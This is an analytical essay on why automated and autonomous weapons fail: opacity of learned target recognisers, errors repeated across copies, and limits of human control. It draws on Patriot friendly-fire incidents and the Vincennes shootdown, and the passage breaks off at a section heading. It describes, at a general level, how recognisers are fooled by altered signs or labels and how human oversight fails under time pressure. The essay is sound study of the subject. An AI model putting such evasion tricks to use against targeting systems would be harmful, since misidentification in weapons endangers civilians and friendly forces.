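# How automated weapons fail: opacity, errors repeated at scale, and the absence of mercy and respect for dignity

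## What automated weapons do, and what counts as failure

An automated weapon uses software to help find, identify, choose or attack targets. Examples range from missile-defence batteries that armies have run for decades to small drones that steer themselves into a vehicle after their radio link drops. An autonomous weapon is an automated weapon that, once someone has activated it, selects and attacks targets without a further human decision. Such weapons predate the current excitement about artificial intelligence. The Israeli Harpy, a drone that seeks out and destroys radar transmitters, arguably qualified in the early 1990s, according to *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, a July 2026 analysis in Just Security.

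Critics claim that automated weapons are distinctively risky for three reasons: people often cannot foresee or explain how they go wrong, one fault can recur in every copy, and the weapons do not understand why anyone would spare an enemy or owe him respect. Critics tend to make these claims together, in words that different speakers use differently. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* notes that states have not agreed on a definition of a lethal autonomous weapon. Much of the debate uses terms from the US Department of Defense's directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), first issued in 2012. Those terms may change. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* starts from a presidential memorandum of June 5, 2026, which gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive.

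### The steps of an engagement

An engagement, the military word for a single attack, has six steps. A sensor detects something against the background. A person or machine tracks it by linking successive sightings into one object with a position, speed and course, then identifies what it is and whose it is. The remaining steps are deciding whether to attack, firing (including any steering on the way to the target), and assessing what the shot hit and whether to continue. Soldiers call this sequence the kill chain. An error at one step carries into later ones, so if the identification is wrong, accurate aim makes the outcome worse.

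In an air-defence battery such as the American Patriot, which links a radar to missile launchers and a control van, software does nearly all of the detecting and tracking because an incoming missile leaves so little time. To identify a track, the software compares its speed, height and path with those of known threats. It also checks for a reply to IFF (identification friend or foe), a coded radio exchange that identifies friendly aircraft. It then ranks the threats and works out when to launch. Depending on the mode, either a crew member must release each missile or the battery launches on its own unless the crew stops it. After a launch, the radar shows whether the track has vanished.

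Attack drones vary more. A human piloted earlier versions of the American Switchblade 600 until software took over for the final dive. In Operation Spiderweb, the Ukrainian raid on Russian airfields in June 2025, operators picked the final targets, but the drones could identify and rank targets by computer vision and correct their own flight path after losing the signal. Ukrainian intelligence describes the Russian V2U, which appeared in February 2025, as performing every step up to the strike without an operator. These examples come from Just Security, and the claim about the V2U comes from Russia's adversary. A drone that destroys itself on impact cannot assess the result, so another sensor has to do that, if it is done at all.

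A target-recommendation system is a kind of decision-support system that proposes or ranks targets. People decide whether to attack, and other units fire. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) describes a decision-support platform, Palantir's MetaConstellation, which combines satellite, radar and acoustic data with social-media posts and runs vision models over the images to detect and track objects. Much of what outsiders know about MetaConstellation comes from Palantir. Decision-support software can also identify what it detects and rank the options for the people deciding.

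It is hard to establish how much armed forces rely on such systems. In Hindustan Times' *U.S. Was Unprepared for Drone Warfare, Pentagon's Emil Michael Says*, the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, put human-led work ahead of AI in developing targets. The same news story links an AI targeting system to the planning of the February 2026 strike that hit a girls' school in Iran and killed more than 100 people. The United States has not released its findings, so it is not known whether the software contributed to the mistake. The trend toward a larger role for AI is clearer. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reports that an April 2026 revision of US targeting doctrine describes future systems in which AI initiates actions while humans monitor them, although a Pentagon official insisted that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously.

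### Who can still step in

Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, uses three levels to describe how much control people keep over a weapon, which can't be determined just by counting the steps its software performs. In semi-autonomous operation (a human "in the loop"), the machine stops and a human must approve each attack. In supervised operation ("on the loop"), it continues unless a human halts it. In fully autonomous operation ("out of the loop"), no human can intervene in time, for example because there is no radio link. Supervised and fully autonomous weapons both count as autonomous weapons because neither needs a further human decision to attack.

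The middle level is hard to pin down because a supervisor needs time to notice that something is wrong, work out what to do and get the order through. Scharre compares the position to that of an inattentive passenger who may grab the wheel of a self-driving car at highway speed in dense traffic, which he calls an illusion of control. The same wheel is a real safeguard in a slow car with an attentive driver. A veto button therefore makes a weapon supervised only if the weapon is slow enough for someone to use it. Requiring a person to approve each attack also adds little control if that person sees only the machine's output.

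The line between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons is also unclear. Under the Department of Defense definition, a semi-autonomous weapon may engage a "specific target group" that an operator has selected, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, but not a general class of target, such as a model of tank. Just Security describes a brigade that sends a swarm of drones against a tank formation that scouts saw 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. The directive does not settle whether the operator has still selected the targets if the drones now hunt for individual tanks in the area.

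The level of control also depends on how people choose to run a weapon, so a maker's description does not establish how the weapon operated on a given day. Anduril's Altius drones can reportedly carry out a whole mission alone, yet in 2023 the company's chief executive said that an operator makes the final call on each attack. The maker of the Turkish Kargu-2 says that a human fully performs its precision strikes, but a 2021 United Nations report on Libya led some analysts to conclude that it had attacked retreating fighters with no data link to an operator. The maker disputes this.

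### Two meanings of failure

On August 21, 2017, the destroyer USS John McCain hit an oil tanker near the Strait of Malacca, and ten sailors died. The Navy at first blamed the crew and reported that the software had performed flawlessly, but later investigations found problems with the ship's navigation software. In *Machine Failing*, the political scientist Jeffrey Ding attributes the contradiction to a narrow definition of software failure, which counts only code that does not meet its performance requirements. Software can meet its requirements and still contribute to deaths if the requirements were bad or the screen confused the crew. More fundamentally, Ding objects that the definition leads investigators to focus on the crew rather than on decisions that procurement officials and contractors made years earlier.

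Scharre instead defines failure from the operator's side, as a loss of effective control, meaning that the system no longer behaves as its operators intend, whatever the cause. Control has two parts. Operators must be able to predict what the system will do where they use it, including the conditions under which it will go wrong, so that they can keep it out of those conditions. They must also be able to correct it when it departs from their intentions. Strength in one part can partly make up for weakness in the other. People leave a household thermostat unattended all day because its behaviour is so easy to predict, but a weapon that is hard to predict needs someone who can stop it quickly. The dangerous combination is poor prediction with no means of correction. How serious the failure is then depends on the weapon's damage potential, which is the harm it can do before someone corrects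 it or it stops.

The Department of Defense takes a view almost this wide. The causes of failure it lists include coding errors, but also human error, faulty interaction between people and machines, jamming, decoys and unanticipated situations on the battlefield.

The wider definition is more useful for weapons because it makes no difference to the person attacked whether the code met its specification. But it measures behaviour against what the operators wanted, and operators can want terrible things. A weapon that carries out a massacre exactly as ordered has not failed in this sense, so whether a weapon is reliable and whether its use is right have to be argued separately.

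### False engagements and missed threats

A weapon can fail by attacking a person or object it should not have attacked, called a false engagement, or by letting a real attacker through. The Patriot has done both. At the start of the Iraq war in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down friendly aircraft. In the last days of the 1991 Gulf War, a battery failed to intercept a Scud missile that struck a US barracks at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 soldiers. Army investigators blamed a timing error that made the system's tracking less precise when the computer ran for long periods. According to Ding, specialists knew about the error and had written a patch, but gave it low priority because they doubted that anyone would run the computer that long without a restart.

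With a given sensor, reducing one kind of error usually means accepting more of the other. Suppose software scores each track and flags it as hostile above some threshold. Of 1,000 tracks, 10 are hostile. At a low threshold the system flags 95% of the hostile tracks and 1% of the harmless ones, which comes to between 9 and 10 of each, so about half of its alarms are wrong. At a stricter threshold it flags only one harmless track in a thousand, but catches 70% of the hostile ones. False alarms fall from about ten to one, and three attackers get through where previously there was less than one on average. (The numbers are invented; the pattern is general whenever hostile tracks are rare and look somewhat like harmless ones.)

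The right threshold for firing depends on how bad each error is. Let *p* be the probability that a track is hostile, *F* the harm of attacking something harmless, and *M* the harm of letting an attacker through. The expected harm is (1 − *p*) × *F* from firing and *p* × *M* from holding fire, so firing is less harmful on average only when *p* is greater than *F* / (*F* + *M*). That threshold is 90% if attacking something harmless is nine times as bad as letting an attacker through, and 10% if the reverse is true.

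Someone has to choose *F* and *M*, because radar cannot measure them. The choice should differ between weapons. A crew under missile attack may die if it waits, whereas a drone that does not fire on a truck that may be harmless often loses only an opportunity. The Department of Defense openly accepts the trade-off. Its definition of minimising failure does not mean reaching the lowest possible risk "by never engaging targets". Only better evidence, which separates hostile from harmless tracks more cleanly, can reduce both errors together.

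### The legal duties

The law of war limits how commanders may make these choices. Four of its main rules on attacks, set out in Additional Protocol I of 1977 to the Geneva Conventions, matter most here. Distinction requires attackers to target only fighters and military objects, never civilians. Proportionality forbids an attack if the attacker expects it to cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the concrete military advantage. Precaution requires commanders to do what is feasible to verify targets and limit civilian harm, and to call off an attack if the target turns out to be the wrong one. The fourth rule forbids attacks on anyone who is out of the fight (hors de combat) through surrender, wounds or capture, as long as that person commits no hostile act and does not try to escape.

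These duties apply at different steps of the engagement. Distinction depends mostly on identification. Proportionality applies at the decision and requires weighing lives against military gain, which no sensor measures. Someone can fall hors de combat between identification and firing, so a correct identification can become wrong within seconds. Precaution applies at every step, and part of it becomes impossible after the launch of a weapon that nobody can recall.

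A false engagement is not automatically a crime. A commander's legal responsibility depends on the information reasonably available at the time, so an honest, reasonable mistake may not break any rule. An attack can also be lawful but morally wrong, a distinction that matters a good deal for mercy.

### Three claims that come apart

Opacity means that the people responsible for a system cannot tell why it acts as it does or when it will err. The claim about scale concerns how errors add up across many units. The claim about moral understanding concerns whether anything in the weapon can treat a man's raised hands as a reason not to fire.

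An ordinary landmine separates them. It explodes when enough weight presses on it, and everyone knows why. Scharre puts mines in the same group as toasters, simple devices with predictable reflexes. Nothing about a mine is opaque in its working, and yet it cannot tell a soldier from a farmer or spare either of them. If an army lays ten thousand of them, the problem of scale arrives as well, still without any opacity. (The US directive on autonomy does not cover mines, which shows how far "autonomous" has drifted towards meaning "sophisticated".)

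A single experimental drone that picks its targets with a neural network is opaque, because a neural network is a program that learns from examples and even its designers may not understand how it works. But the harm it can do is limited, since there is only one drone, with limited fuel and one warhead. A remedy has to match the objection it is meant to address, and making the drone easier to understand would address its opacity but not the moral objection.

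None of the claims shows by itself that a weapon is worse than the usual alternative, a human soldier. Soldiers misidentify people, panic and tire, and some commit atrocities. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) recalls leading a platoon of US Army Rangers in a night-and-day firefight in the mountains of Afghanistan in August 2009. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in. His snipers reported movement through their scopes, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He gave permission to fire, his men shot at the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded.

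Ramos thinks that software which combined the sensor feeds and flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome. He still opposes letting a machine make the decision in close ground combat, where so much depends on reading people's intentions, though he allows that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean. His story supports his case for the software better than his case against letting a machine decide. It shows careful human judgment going wrong when several sources agreed, but one episode can't show how often a machine would have done better or worse. That would require comparing the error rates of people and machines, and the kinds of error each makes, on the same task and under the same smoke, fatigue and deception. The comparison should also include a soldier with good software. Scharre compares autonomous weapons with semi-autonomous ones for this reason.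 He is less worried that machines err more often than people do than that an error can go on for longer when no human approves each attack.

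## Opacity: when no one can say why or when a weapon will err

Opacity can mean not knowing why a weapon acts as it does or not knowing when it will err, and people can know one without the other. A radar crew may know from long experience that false tracks appear near a certain mountain but have no idea why. An engineer may understand every rule in a classification program and still not foresee which aircraft it will misclassify tomorrow. Knowing when a weapon errs is usually more useful for controlling it, because a crew can then allow for the errors even if no one can explain them.

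Opacity can come from a learned model whose inner workings contain no reasons a person can read, from unforeseen interactions among parts, or from an operator not knowing what the machine is doing. One accident can involve more than one of these causes, but each needs a different remedy.

### A model without readable reasons

Older targeting software follows rules that people wrote. A programmer can find the line of code that identifies a missile by a certain speed and angle of descent, and change it. A neural network has no such line because it is a long chain of arithmetic. The first layer multiplies the brightness of each pixel by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the results, typically sets negative sums to zero, and passes the results to the next layer, which does the same with its own weights. The last layer produces a score for each label, such as "tank" or "truck". During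 training, the software compares these scores with the correct labels on thousands of example images and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. After enough rounds, the scores are right for most of the examples.

Anyone with access to the network can print out all its weights, but no single weight means "has a turret". The difference between tanks and trucks is spread across a great many weights, each of which also affects the other labels. *Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2016), a paper from the United Nations' disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, says that even the people running a weapon system of this kind do not fully understand the logic it has learned, that engineers cannot formally prove how it will behave, and that the methods for examining what it has learned were crude at the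 time. Browne and Bailey still write in *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty* (2025) that tracing how an input leads to an output in a complex network can be functionally impossible.

### Parts that interact

A system can also surprise its builders even when they understand every part. Twenty components form 190 possible pairs and 1,140 possible groups of three, not counting variations in settings or the order of events. Testers can check each component and many of the pairs and still miss the combination that causes a failure.

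In 1979 American missile-warning computers reported a major Soviet nuclear attack, and the United States began preparing to retaliate. *Machine Failing* traces the alarm to coincidences that included someone loading data from a training tape just as a circuit at a ground station briefly failed. Each event was easy to understand by itself. People watching a system may also reject correct evidence of an interaction because it does not fit their understanding of the system. UNIDIR notes that operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, also in 1979, disbelieved some of their instruments because the readings did not fit what they thought the plant could do.

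### An operator who cannot see what the machine is doing

On July 3, 1988, the US cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz and killed all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis combat system, which tracks and classifies aircraft, had correct altitude data showing the airliner climbing, but the crew reported that it was descending towards them as an attacker would.

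Ding discusses several ways this could have happened. In all of them, the computer had the right information but the sailors who needed it did not. The display didn't show how fast altitude was changing, so operators had to compare readings taken at different times, in their heads or on scratch pads, during combat. They may also have misread a falling range as a falling altitude. Or the computer may have given the airliner a new track number and assigned its old one to a US Navy aircraft landing on a carrier some way off. Sailors who asked for an update under the old number would then have received accurate data about the Navy aircraft, which really was descending.

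Opacity in this sense varies from person to person. The designer of a combat system may fully understand behavior that the officer at the console can only guess at.

### Secrecy, complexity and unpredictability

Secrecy, like opacity, makes a weapon hard to judge, but it means that someone knows how the weapon works and will not tell. The manufacturer of a missile battery may keep its classification rules from the public, and publishing them would solve that problem, whereas publishing a neural network's weights would explain very little about its errors. Secrecy can still make a weapon opaque to its crew if the people who know about a weakness never pass it on.

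Complexity often causes opacity, but they are different properties. An accountant with enough patience can trace any single payment through a million-line payroll program. Yet no one may be able to explain why a neural network with only a few thousand weights classified an image as "truck".

Unpredictability is the property most easily confused with opacity, but a system can have one without the other. Nobody can say how a fair die will land, although the reason is well understood. A recogniser that has sorted the same kind of parcel on the same conveyor belt for years may be highly predictable even though nobody has explained how it reaches its answers. UNIDIR calls machine-learning systems stochastic, meaning that chance plays a part in them, but for most image recognisers the chance enters during training. Once trained, such a network normally gives the same answer every time to exactly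 the same image, but it is hard to know what it will answer for an image nobody has tried.

Armed forces even welcome some unpredictability. UNIDIR observes that a commander would not want friendly autonomous weapons to be so predictable that the enemy can counter them. Ideally, only a weapon's own side could predict what it will do, but that is hard to achieve when the enemy can watch it in action.

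### The Tornado: an aircraft that fitted the profile of a missile

People wrote the classification rules of the Patriot batteries that went to Iraq in 2003. Nothing in the inquiries suggests that a learned model played any part in the two shootdowns, so they show how much opacity can arise without machine learning.

Shortly before 3 a.m. on March 23, a Royal Air Force Tornado returning from a mission over Iraq had just begun its descent towards an air base in Kuwait. A US Patriot crew was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles. The battery's software classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar transmitters, and the symbol on the crew's screen indicated that it was heading straight for them. The battery sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) challenge and got no reply. The crew fired in self-defence, as their rules of engagement allowed, and killed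 both airmen.

The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the RAF inquiry, which found eight contributory factors. One was the classification criteria. They were very broad because they were based on the many anti-radiation missiles available around the world, and a Tornado descending to land met them. The board of inquiry thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq.

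The crew had about a minute to decide. Their training had taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. It had focused on generic threats and included little on how to spot a false alarm. If they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the track when the Tornado's flight path changed.

The crew also had little outside information with which to check the symbol on the screen. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could reach battalion headquarters only by radio relay through another battery. (The inquiry calls this "autonomous" operation, meaning that the battery was working alone, not that it attacked without a human decision.) The isolation may also explain why the battery had not loaded the codes for Mode 1, an unencrypted form of IFF that every coalition aircraft in Iraq used. The battery's equipment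 for the encrypted Mode 4 was working, but the Tornado's was not, most likely because of a power failure. The aircrew could follow the procedure for aircraft with failed IFF only if they knew about the failure, and some power failures gave no warning in the cockpit.

Most of this is operator opacity, and it affected both crews. The airmen could not tell that their aircraft was not answering identification signals, and the soldiers could not tell that "anti-radiation missile" meant little more than "fits a very broad profile and has not answered". The criteria themselves would have been clear to anyone who read them. According to *Machine Failing*, operational tests had already revealed the risk that Patriots would mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles, but nobody had corrected the problem or covered it in the crews' training. The interaction between the broad criteria and the missing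 reply also played a part. The board judged that a Mode 4 reply would have prevented both the classification and the attack, however broad the criteria.

US Central Command officials gave a narrower explanation in *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), a US military news story, where they blamed the misidentification on the failure of the aircraft's IFF. That failure was a cause, but it does not explain why silence and an ordinary descent were enough to make a friendly aircraft a target.

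### The F/A-18: a safeguard that changed the meaning of an order

After the Tornado shootdown, commanders wanted a second look before any launch. They tried to get one by putting the launchers on standby, so that no track could lead to a launch until someone returned a launcher to ready. Units otherwise kept their batteries in automatic mode, in which a battery fires unless an operator stops it. This account comes from *Patriot Wars* by Hawley (2017), an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who had worked on and off with the Patriot for more than 35 years.

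On April 2 the system reported a ballistic missile that did not exist. Hawley attributes the false track to electromagnetic interference affecting the radar. The tactical director, the officer overseeing engagements at the battalion's command post, ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready," meaning that the batteries should prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode and their computers held a track that qualified for attack, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor uses its own seeker for the last part of its flight. Since there was no missile to find, the seeker locked on to a US Navy F/A-18, and the pilot died.

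The most important factor here was the interaction between the false tracks, the automatic mode, the launchers on standby and the order. An expert could explain the first three, and the order was a natural one to give, but together they produced a launch that the man who gave the order did not intend. Commanders had introduced the standby rule to make the weapon safer, but it made an order to get ready close to an order to fire. Operator opacity also contributed, because the tactical director either did not know which mode the batteries were in or did not remember it under pressure.

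That, at least, is Hawley's account. According to a press report in the AI Incident Database, based on Central Command's summary, the battery mistook the jet itself for an Iraqi missile, and the air-defence headquarters then wrongly designated its path as a missile track. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* cites a 2019 Center for Naval Analyses report, in which the Patriot recommended firing and the operator agreed "without independent scrutiny of the information available to him".

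These accounts may be partly reconcilable. Ding explains that Patriot radars working close together and tracking the same aircraft could generate false ballistic trajectories, so a real jet may have caused the phantom missile. It is harder to reconcile the account in which an operator approves a recommendation with the one in which an officer's order accidentally causes a launch. Preventing the first kind of error calls for more scrutiny of the machine's advice, while preventing the second calls for a clear sign of which mode the battery is in. The Defense Science Board (2005), a Pentagon advisory committee that reviewed the Patriot's performance, acknowledged that investigators often had too little data to determine the exact causes of the war's friendly-fire incidents.

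The board's figures help explain why crews trusted the system. Coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights, while only nine ballistic missiles threatened the areas that the Patriots were defending. The batteries engaged all nine and almost certainly stopped at least eight. Two shootdowns amount to roughly one for every 20,000 flights, so a crew could have watched friendly aircraft pass safely for weeks without any hint of the problem. But an error too rare for any one crew to notice can still account for a large share of what a weapon destroys. By Hawley's count, two of 11 engagements, or 18%, hit friendly aircraft.

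The Army later changed its practice. Brookings cites an Army manual under which crews may engage aircraft, helicopters and cruise missiles only in manual mode, where a human decides whether to fire. Against ballistic and anti-radiation missiles, crews may use either mode and typically use automatic. But which rule applies depends on how the software classifies the target, and in 2003 it classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, so the manual-mode rule would not have covered it. If the false track in the second case was labelled a ballistic missile, as Hawley says, the rule would not have covered that engagement either.

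### How a learned target recogniser errs

Hawley and others called the Patriot's rules brittle because they performed well in expected situations but could not cope with unusual or ambiguous ones. Learned recognisers can be brittle too, and it is harder to find out where they will fail because they have no written criteria to inspect.

Some errors begin in the training data. A network learns whatever pattern most easily reduces its mistakes on the training examples, which may not be the pattern the designers had in mind. Suppose that nearly all the pictures of missile launchers come from a desert range and nearly all the pictures of lorries from towns. A network can then score well by detecting sand. Such a network will pass a test on more pictures from the same collection, because the shortcut works there too, but it will mistake a lorry in the desert for a missile launcher.

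Automated weapons can also err when conditions change. Browne and Bailey give the examples of a vision system trained mostly on desert terrain that struggles in jungle, and a recogniser that works well in clear weather but falters in fog. They argue that mechanical systems usually fail in predictable, repeatable ways, whereas AI failures depend on context and are hard to anticipate. Popular Science's *Autonomous war machines could make costly mistakes on future battlefields*, which reports on a later UNIDIR study of data problems, describes how an executive of a military sensor company demonstrated a targeting algorithm in October 2020 that could supposedly tell military vehicles from civilian ones. In the demonstration video, the algorithm marked a tree and a person walking through a car park as identical targets.

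An enemy can look for ways to cause such errors. Researchers put tape on a 35 mph speed-limit sign so that the 3 looked a little more like an 8, and a Tesla in self-driving mode accelerated to 85. Others stuck a paper label reading "iPod" on an apple, and an object recogniser classified it as an iPod. Popular Science reports both cases and gives the hypothetical example of a robot clearing explosives from a street that misses a bomb because someone has written "soccer ball" on it. Neither trick would fool a person for long, but someone defending against a recogniser only needs to find a change that alters its output, even if people would notice it.

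Recognisers are often just as confident when they are wrong, partly because of how many of them turn scores into percentages. They usually raise the number *e* (about 2.72) to the power of each score, then divide each result by the total. If the scores are 5 for tank, 2 for truck and 1 for tree, the results are about 148, 7 and 3, so "tank" gets 148 out of 158, or 94%. That 94% is the share "tank" gets among the available labels, not how often the system is right. If the camera is pointing at a playground slide, the three shares still add up to 100%, and one of them can still be very high.

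Engineers can calibrate confidence scores by checking them against results and adjusting them until images scored at 95% are identified correctly about 95% of the time. The calibration holds for conditions like those of the check. In other conditions the scores may be wrong, and then even a carefully chosen threshold gives no protection. Suppose a recogniser reports 95% but is right only 60% of the time because the weather has changed, and the commander uses the 90% threshold from the earlier example, where a false engagement is nine times as bad as a missed attacker. The weapon should fire according to the reported figure. But at the true figure, firing carries an expected harm of 0.4 × 9 = 3.6, compared with 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 for holding fire.

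These examples show how recognisers can go wrong but do not measure how often fielded ones do. The car park was a single demonstration, the car and the apple were civilian experiments, and Browne and Bailey are making a general argument about military AI. A maker who had tested widely in snow, smoke and jungle could fairly reply that the desert examples do not apply to its product. Browne and Bailey's stronger point is about errors that testing has not revealed, and they quote an assessment of current AI models that "it is difficult to anticipate their competence boundaries". Soldiers who know that a camera confuses trees with people can look out for that error. Popular Science contrasts this with an infrared sensor that mistakes several radiators close together for people. Because that error never came up in testing, the soldiers would have no reason to doubt the machine until the shooting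 was over.

### Does opacity defeat control?

The argument from opacity is that people cannot control an opaque weapon, because controlling a weapon requires foreseeing its limits, and opacity hides them.

This argument is too broad, because the ability to stop a machine in time can make up for poor foresight. A recogniser that suggests targets to an analyst who has an hour and an independent source of images may be opaque but still under control. The first step, that control requires foresight, holds for weapons that act out of contact or faster than anyone can correct them. The second step, that opacity hides a weapon's limits, follows only if "opaque" means that people do not know when the weapon will err, not merely why.

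One objection is that human minds are opaque too, so opacity alone does not rule out control. No commander can inspect a soldier's neurons, and soldiers are often poor judges of why they fired, yet armies still arm them and commanders still control infantry platoons.

The usual reply is that people know a good deal about how other people fail. A sergeant expects a tired private to mistake a tractor for an armoured vehicle at dusk, but not to mistake a tree for a pedestrian in daylight, or an apple for whatever a label on it says. The sergeant can also ask the private what he saw. The answer may be partly wrong, but the sergeant can check it against what is on the ground. A neural network's recommendation may come with no comparable explanation. Maaike Verbruggen, a researcher in Brussels quoted in Popular Science, asks how a soldier can assess whether a recommendation is right with no idea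 why the machine reached it.

Human errors can kill even when they are of a familiar kind. The crew of the Vincennes wrongly reported that an airliner was descending, and nobody around them recognised the mistake in time. But armies have had a very long time to learn the usual weaknesses of soldiers and to build training, ranks and procedures around them. They have no such experience with each new recognition system, and some of what they learn about one version may not hold after its makers retrain it.

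A more damaging objection is that a system can be predictable without being explainable. Doctors prescribed aspirin for some seventy years before anyone worked out how it acts, and their patients were not wrong to take it. On this view, a commander needs a weapon with a good record in relevant conditions and can do without an explanation of how it works. An explanation would not guarantee safety anyway, since the Patriot's rules were explainable and a Patriot still shot down the Tornado.

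For some weapons this seems right. If a ship's gun fires only at small, very fast objects coming in from open sea, for a few minutes at a time, conditions vary little and a long record is good evidence of how it will perform in the next engagement. But a record covers only the conditions in which it was gathered. Brookings quotes Arthur Holland Michel, who later wrote the UNIDIR study and who argues that the battlefield will always vary more than the data engineers use to build and verify a system. The problem is worse for weapons than for aspirin because an enemy can study how to make them fail. If an odd pattern of paint defeats a recogniser but would turn up by accident only once in 10,000 encounters, ordinary trials may never reveal it, while an enemy who discovers it can use it every time.

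An explanation of how a weapon recognises targets can let people predict its errors in untested conditions, which a test record alone does not allow. Someone who knows that a recogniser depends on engine heat, for example, can work out without a trial that it will miss a vehicle with a cold engine and may react to a generator. A partial explanation may be enough if it covers the features that the recogniser's answer depends on.

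The argument therefore applies to a narrower class of weapons than its wording suggests. It is strong where the surroundings vary, an enemy is trying to deceive the weapon, and nobody can intervene in time, and it weakens as any of these becomes less true. It does not depend on machine learning. The Patriot followed explicit rules, but its operators still had only about a minute to act and very little idea of the system's limits.

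Opacity also makes it harder to decide who answers for a mistake. Holland Michel argues in Popular Science that it is easy to say humans must be accountable, but hard to apply that to a failure nobody could have anticipated with existing tests. One answer is to hold people responsible for fielding a weapon when they knew they did not fully understand its limits. That is fair to a commander or a ministry, but much less fair to the operator on duty, who may never have learned that the limits were unknown.

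### Three explanations of the accidents

How far people can reduce this opacity depends partly on why such accidents happen. The sociologist Charles Perrow gave a pessimistic answer in his 1984 book *Normal Accidents*. He argued that accidents are inevitable in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. In a complex system, parts interact in ways operators cannot directly see. In a tightly coupled one, there is no slack, so what happens in one part immediately affects another. No organisation can fully manage both features, because they require opposite kinds of control. Tight coupling requires central authority, since a small mishap can spread before people have time to confer, while complexity requires decisions on the spot by people who understand the details.

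High-reliability theory grew out of the study of organisations that run hazardous technology with fewer accidents than one would expect, such as aircraft-carrier crews, the US nuclear navy and air traffic controllers. Its proponents credit constant attention to possible failures, hard training, willingness to learn from mistakes, and deference to experienced people even when they depart from procedure. UNIDIR reproduces a comparison by the political scientist Scott Sagan between this theory and the normal-accidents view. High-reliability theorists expect organisations to put safety first and to learn by trial and error, while normal-accidents theorists see safety as one goal among several and expect faulty reports and denials of responsibility to hinder learning.

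Ding objects that both theories concentrate on what happens after a military receives its software, and he examines how that software is developed. American military software has typically followed a "waterfall" sequence in which officials fix the requirements, contractors design and build, and operators give input near the end, when changes are slow and expensive. He cites an estimate, from a study of military aviation mishaps, that 70 to 90% of decisions affecting safety are made in the concept stage. Confusing displays and known defects then reach the field. Hawley told him that an early Patriot interface was so sensitive that an insect landing on it could change the settings. The Army fielded it anyway because it had already spent the money.

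Of the two Patriot shootdowns, the F/A-18 fits Perrow's theory of normal accidents better. Phantom tracks, automatic mode and the standby rule combined in a way that few people would have foreseen, with little time to intervene. The standby rule even fits the theory's claim that an added safeguard can create new interactions and hide them. Scharre also reads both shootdowns as normal accidents, and Ding accepts much of this for the F/A-18. But the Tornado shootdown is not the kind of accident the theory was made for, because people had good reason to expect it. It resulted from broad criteria and poor IFF, and the false-track problem played no part. The Defense Science Board had seen IFF perform badly in many training exercises and said it was puzzled that this had never led to a robust fix.

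Hawley's history supports the high-reliability account, at least as a description of what was missing. Anecdotal reports described near misses with friendly aircraft in the 1991 war. Afterwards the Army used less experienced crews, trained them less, and relied more on automatic mode. Hawley had warned against this in an unpublished 1992 paper. He says a senior technical specialist on the Army's inquiry told him years later that the paper had predicted everything that happened. Hawley is not a neutral judge of his own foresight, but the failure to learn from near misses is what high-reliability theorists warn about.

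Ding doubts that better crews would have made much difference with so little time and information. The Ministry of Defence summary of the Tornado case partly suggests otherwise. A delay would probably have led the software to reclassify the track, and the board criticised training that had not prepared the crew for false alarms. A crew that had practised on them might have held fire a little longer, but doing so against a real anti-radiation missile could have killed that crew.

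Ding's strongest evidence is that people knew of specific faults before the accidents and did not fix them. This evidence needs some caution, since any large weapon has a long list of known defects and it is easy to pick out the fatal one afterwards. For example, Matt Jaffe, an engineer on the Aegis project, pushed for the display to show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. His managers refused, which looks terrible after the Vincennes shootdown. But Jaffe grants that some of their reasons were valid, such as the limited space on the screen and the risk of overloading the crew with information.

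As a contrast, Ding describes the evacuation of Kabul in August 2021, which took more than 120,000 people out of the country. The US Air Force scheduled flights with software that its own developers had built in short cycles with constant user feedback. When the number of flights overwhelmed the program, the developers worked out fixes with those users within 12 hours. This is encouraging for scheduling software, but a Patriot crew with a minute to decide cannot wait 12 hours, and no enemy was trying to fool the airlift's planning tool. Ding also relies on a single success, chosen to illustrate the theory.

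The explanations overlap more than the academic dispute suggests. Hawley blames how the Army bought the Patriot as well as how it trained people to use it. Poor development can create both the hidden interactions that worried Perrow and the helpless crews that worry high-reliability theorists. Ding's account seems to me the most useful for the Tornado, because it identifies a point at which someone already knew enough to act, but it is less convincing for the F/A-18.

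Learned recognisers weaken all three. Crews build reliability by watching a machine and stepping in, and UNIDIR doubts that a culture of reliability is enough for weapons that operate largely without human oversight and whose internal processes are hard to observe. Earlier feedback from operators would help, because they could tell developers about dust, decoys and the vehicles farmers drive, and developers could then collect better training images. But there may be no one at any stage of development who knows where a learned recogniser will fail, whereas testers had found the Patriot's weakness and someone could have warned the crew.

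## Failure at scale: the same fault in every copy

An army that buys a thousand drones of one model will usually load the same software into all of them, so any software fault will be in every drone. Critics call this a problem of scale, but they use "scale" to mean four different things.

Many copies can share one fault and fail together. A single weapon can repeat the same mistake until someone stops it. A system with a low error rate can still make mistakes that affect many people if it handles enough targets, even when nothing unusual happens. Systems can also set each other off in a cascade, possibly while all of them work as their designers intended.

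One accident can involve several of these, but they call for different precautions. Being able to stop a weapon quickly limits a repeated mistake but does little about a long target list that contained wrong names from the start.

### What correlation does to the number of failures

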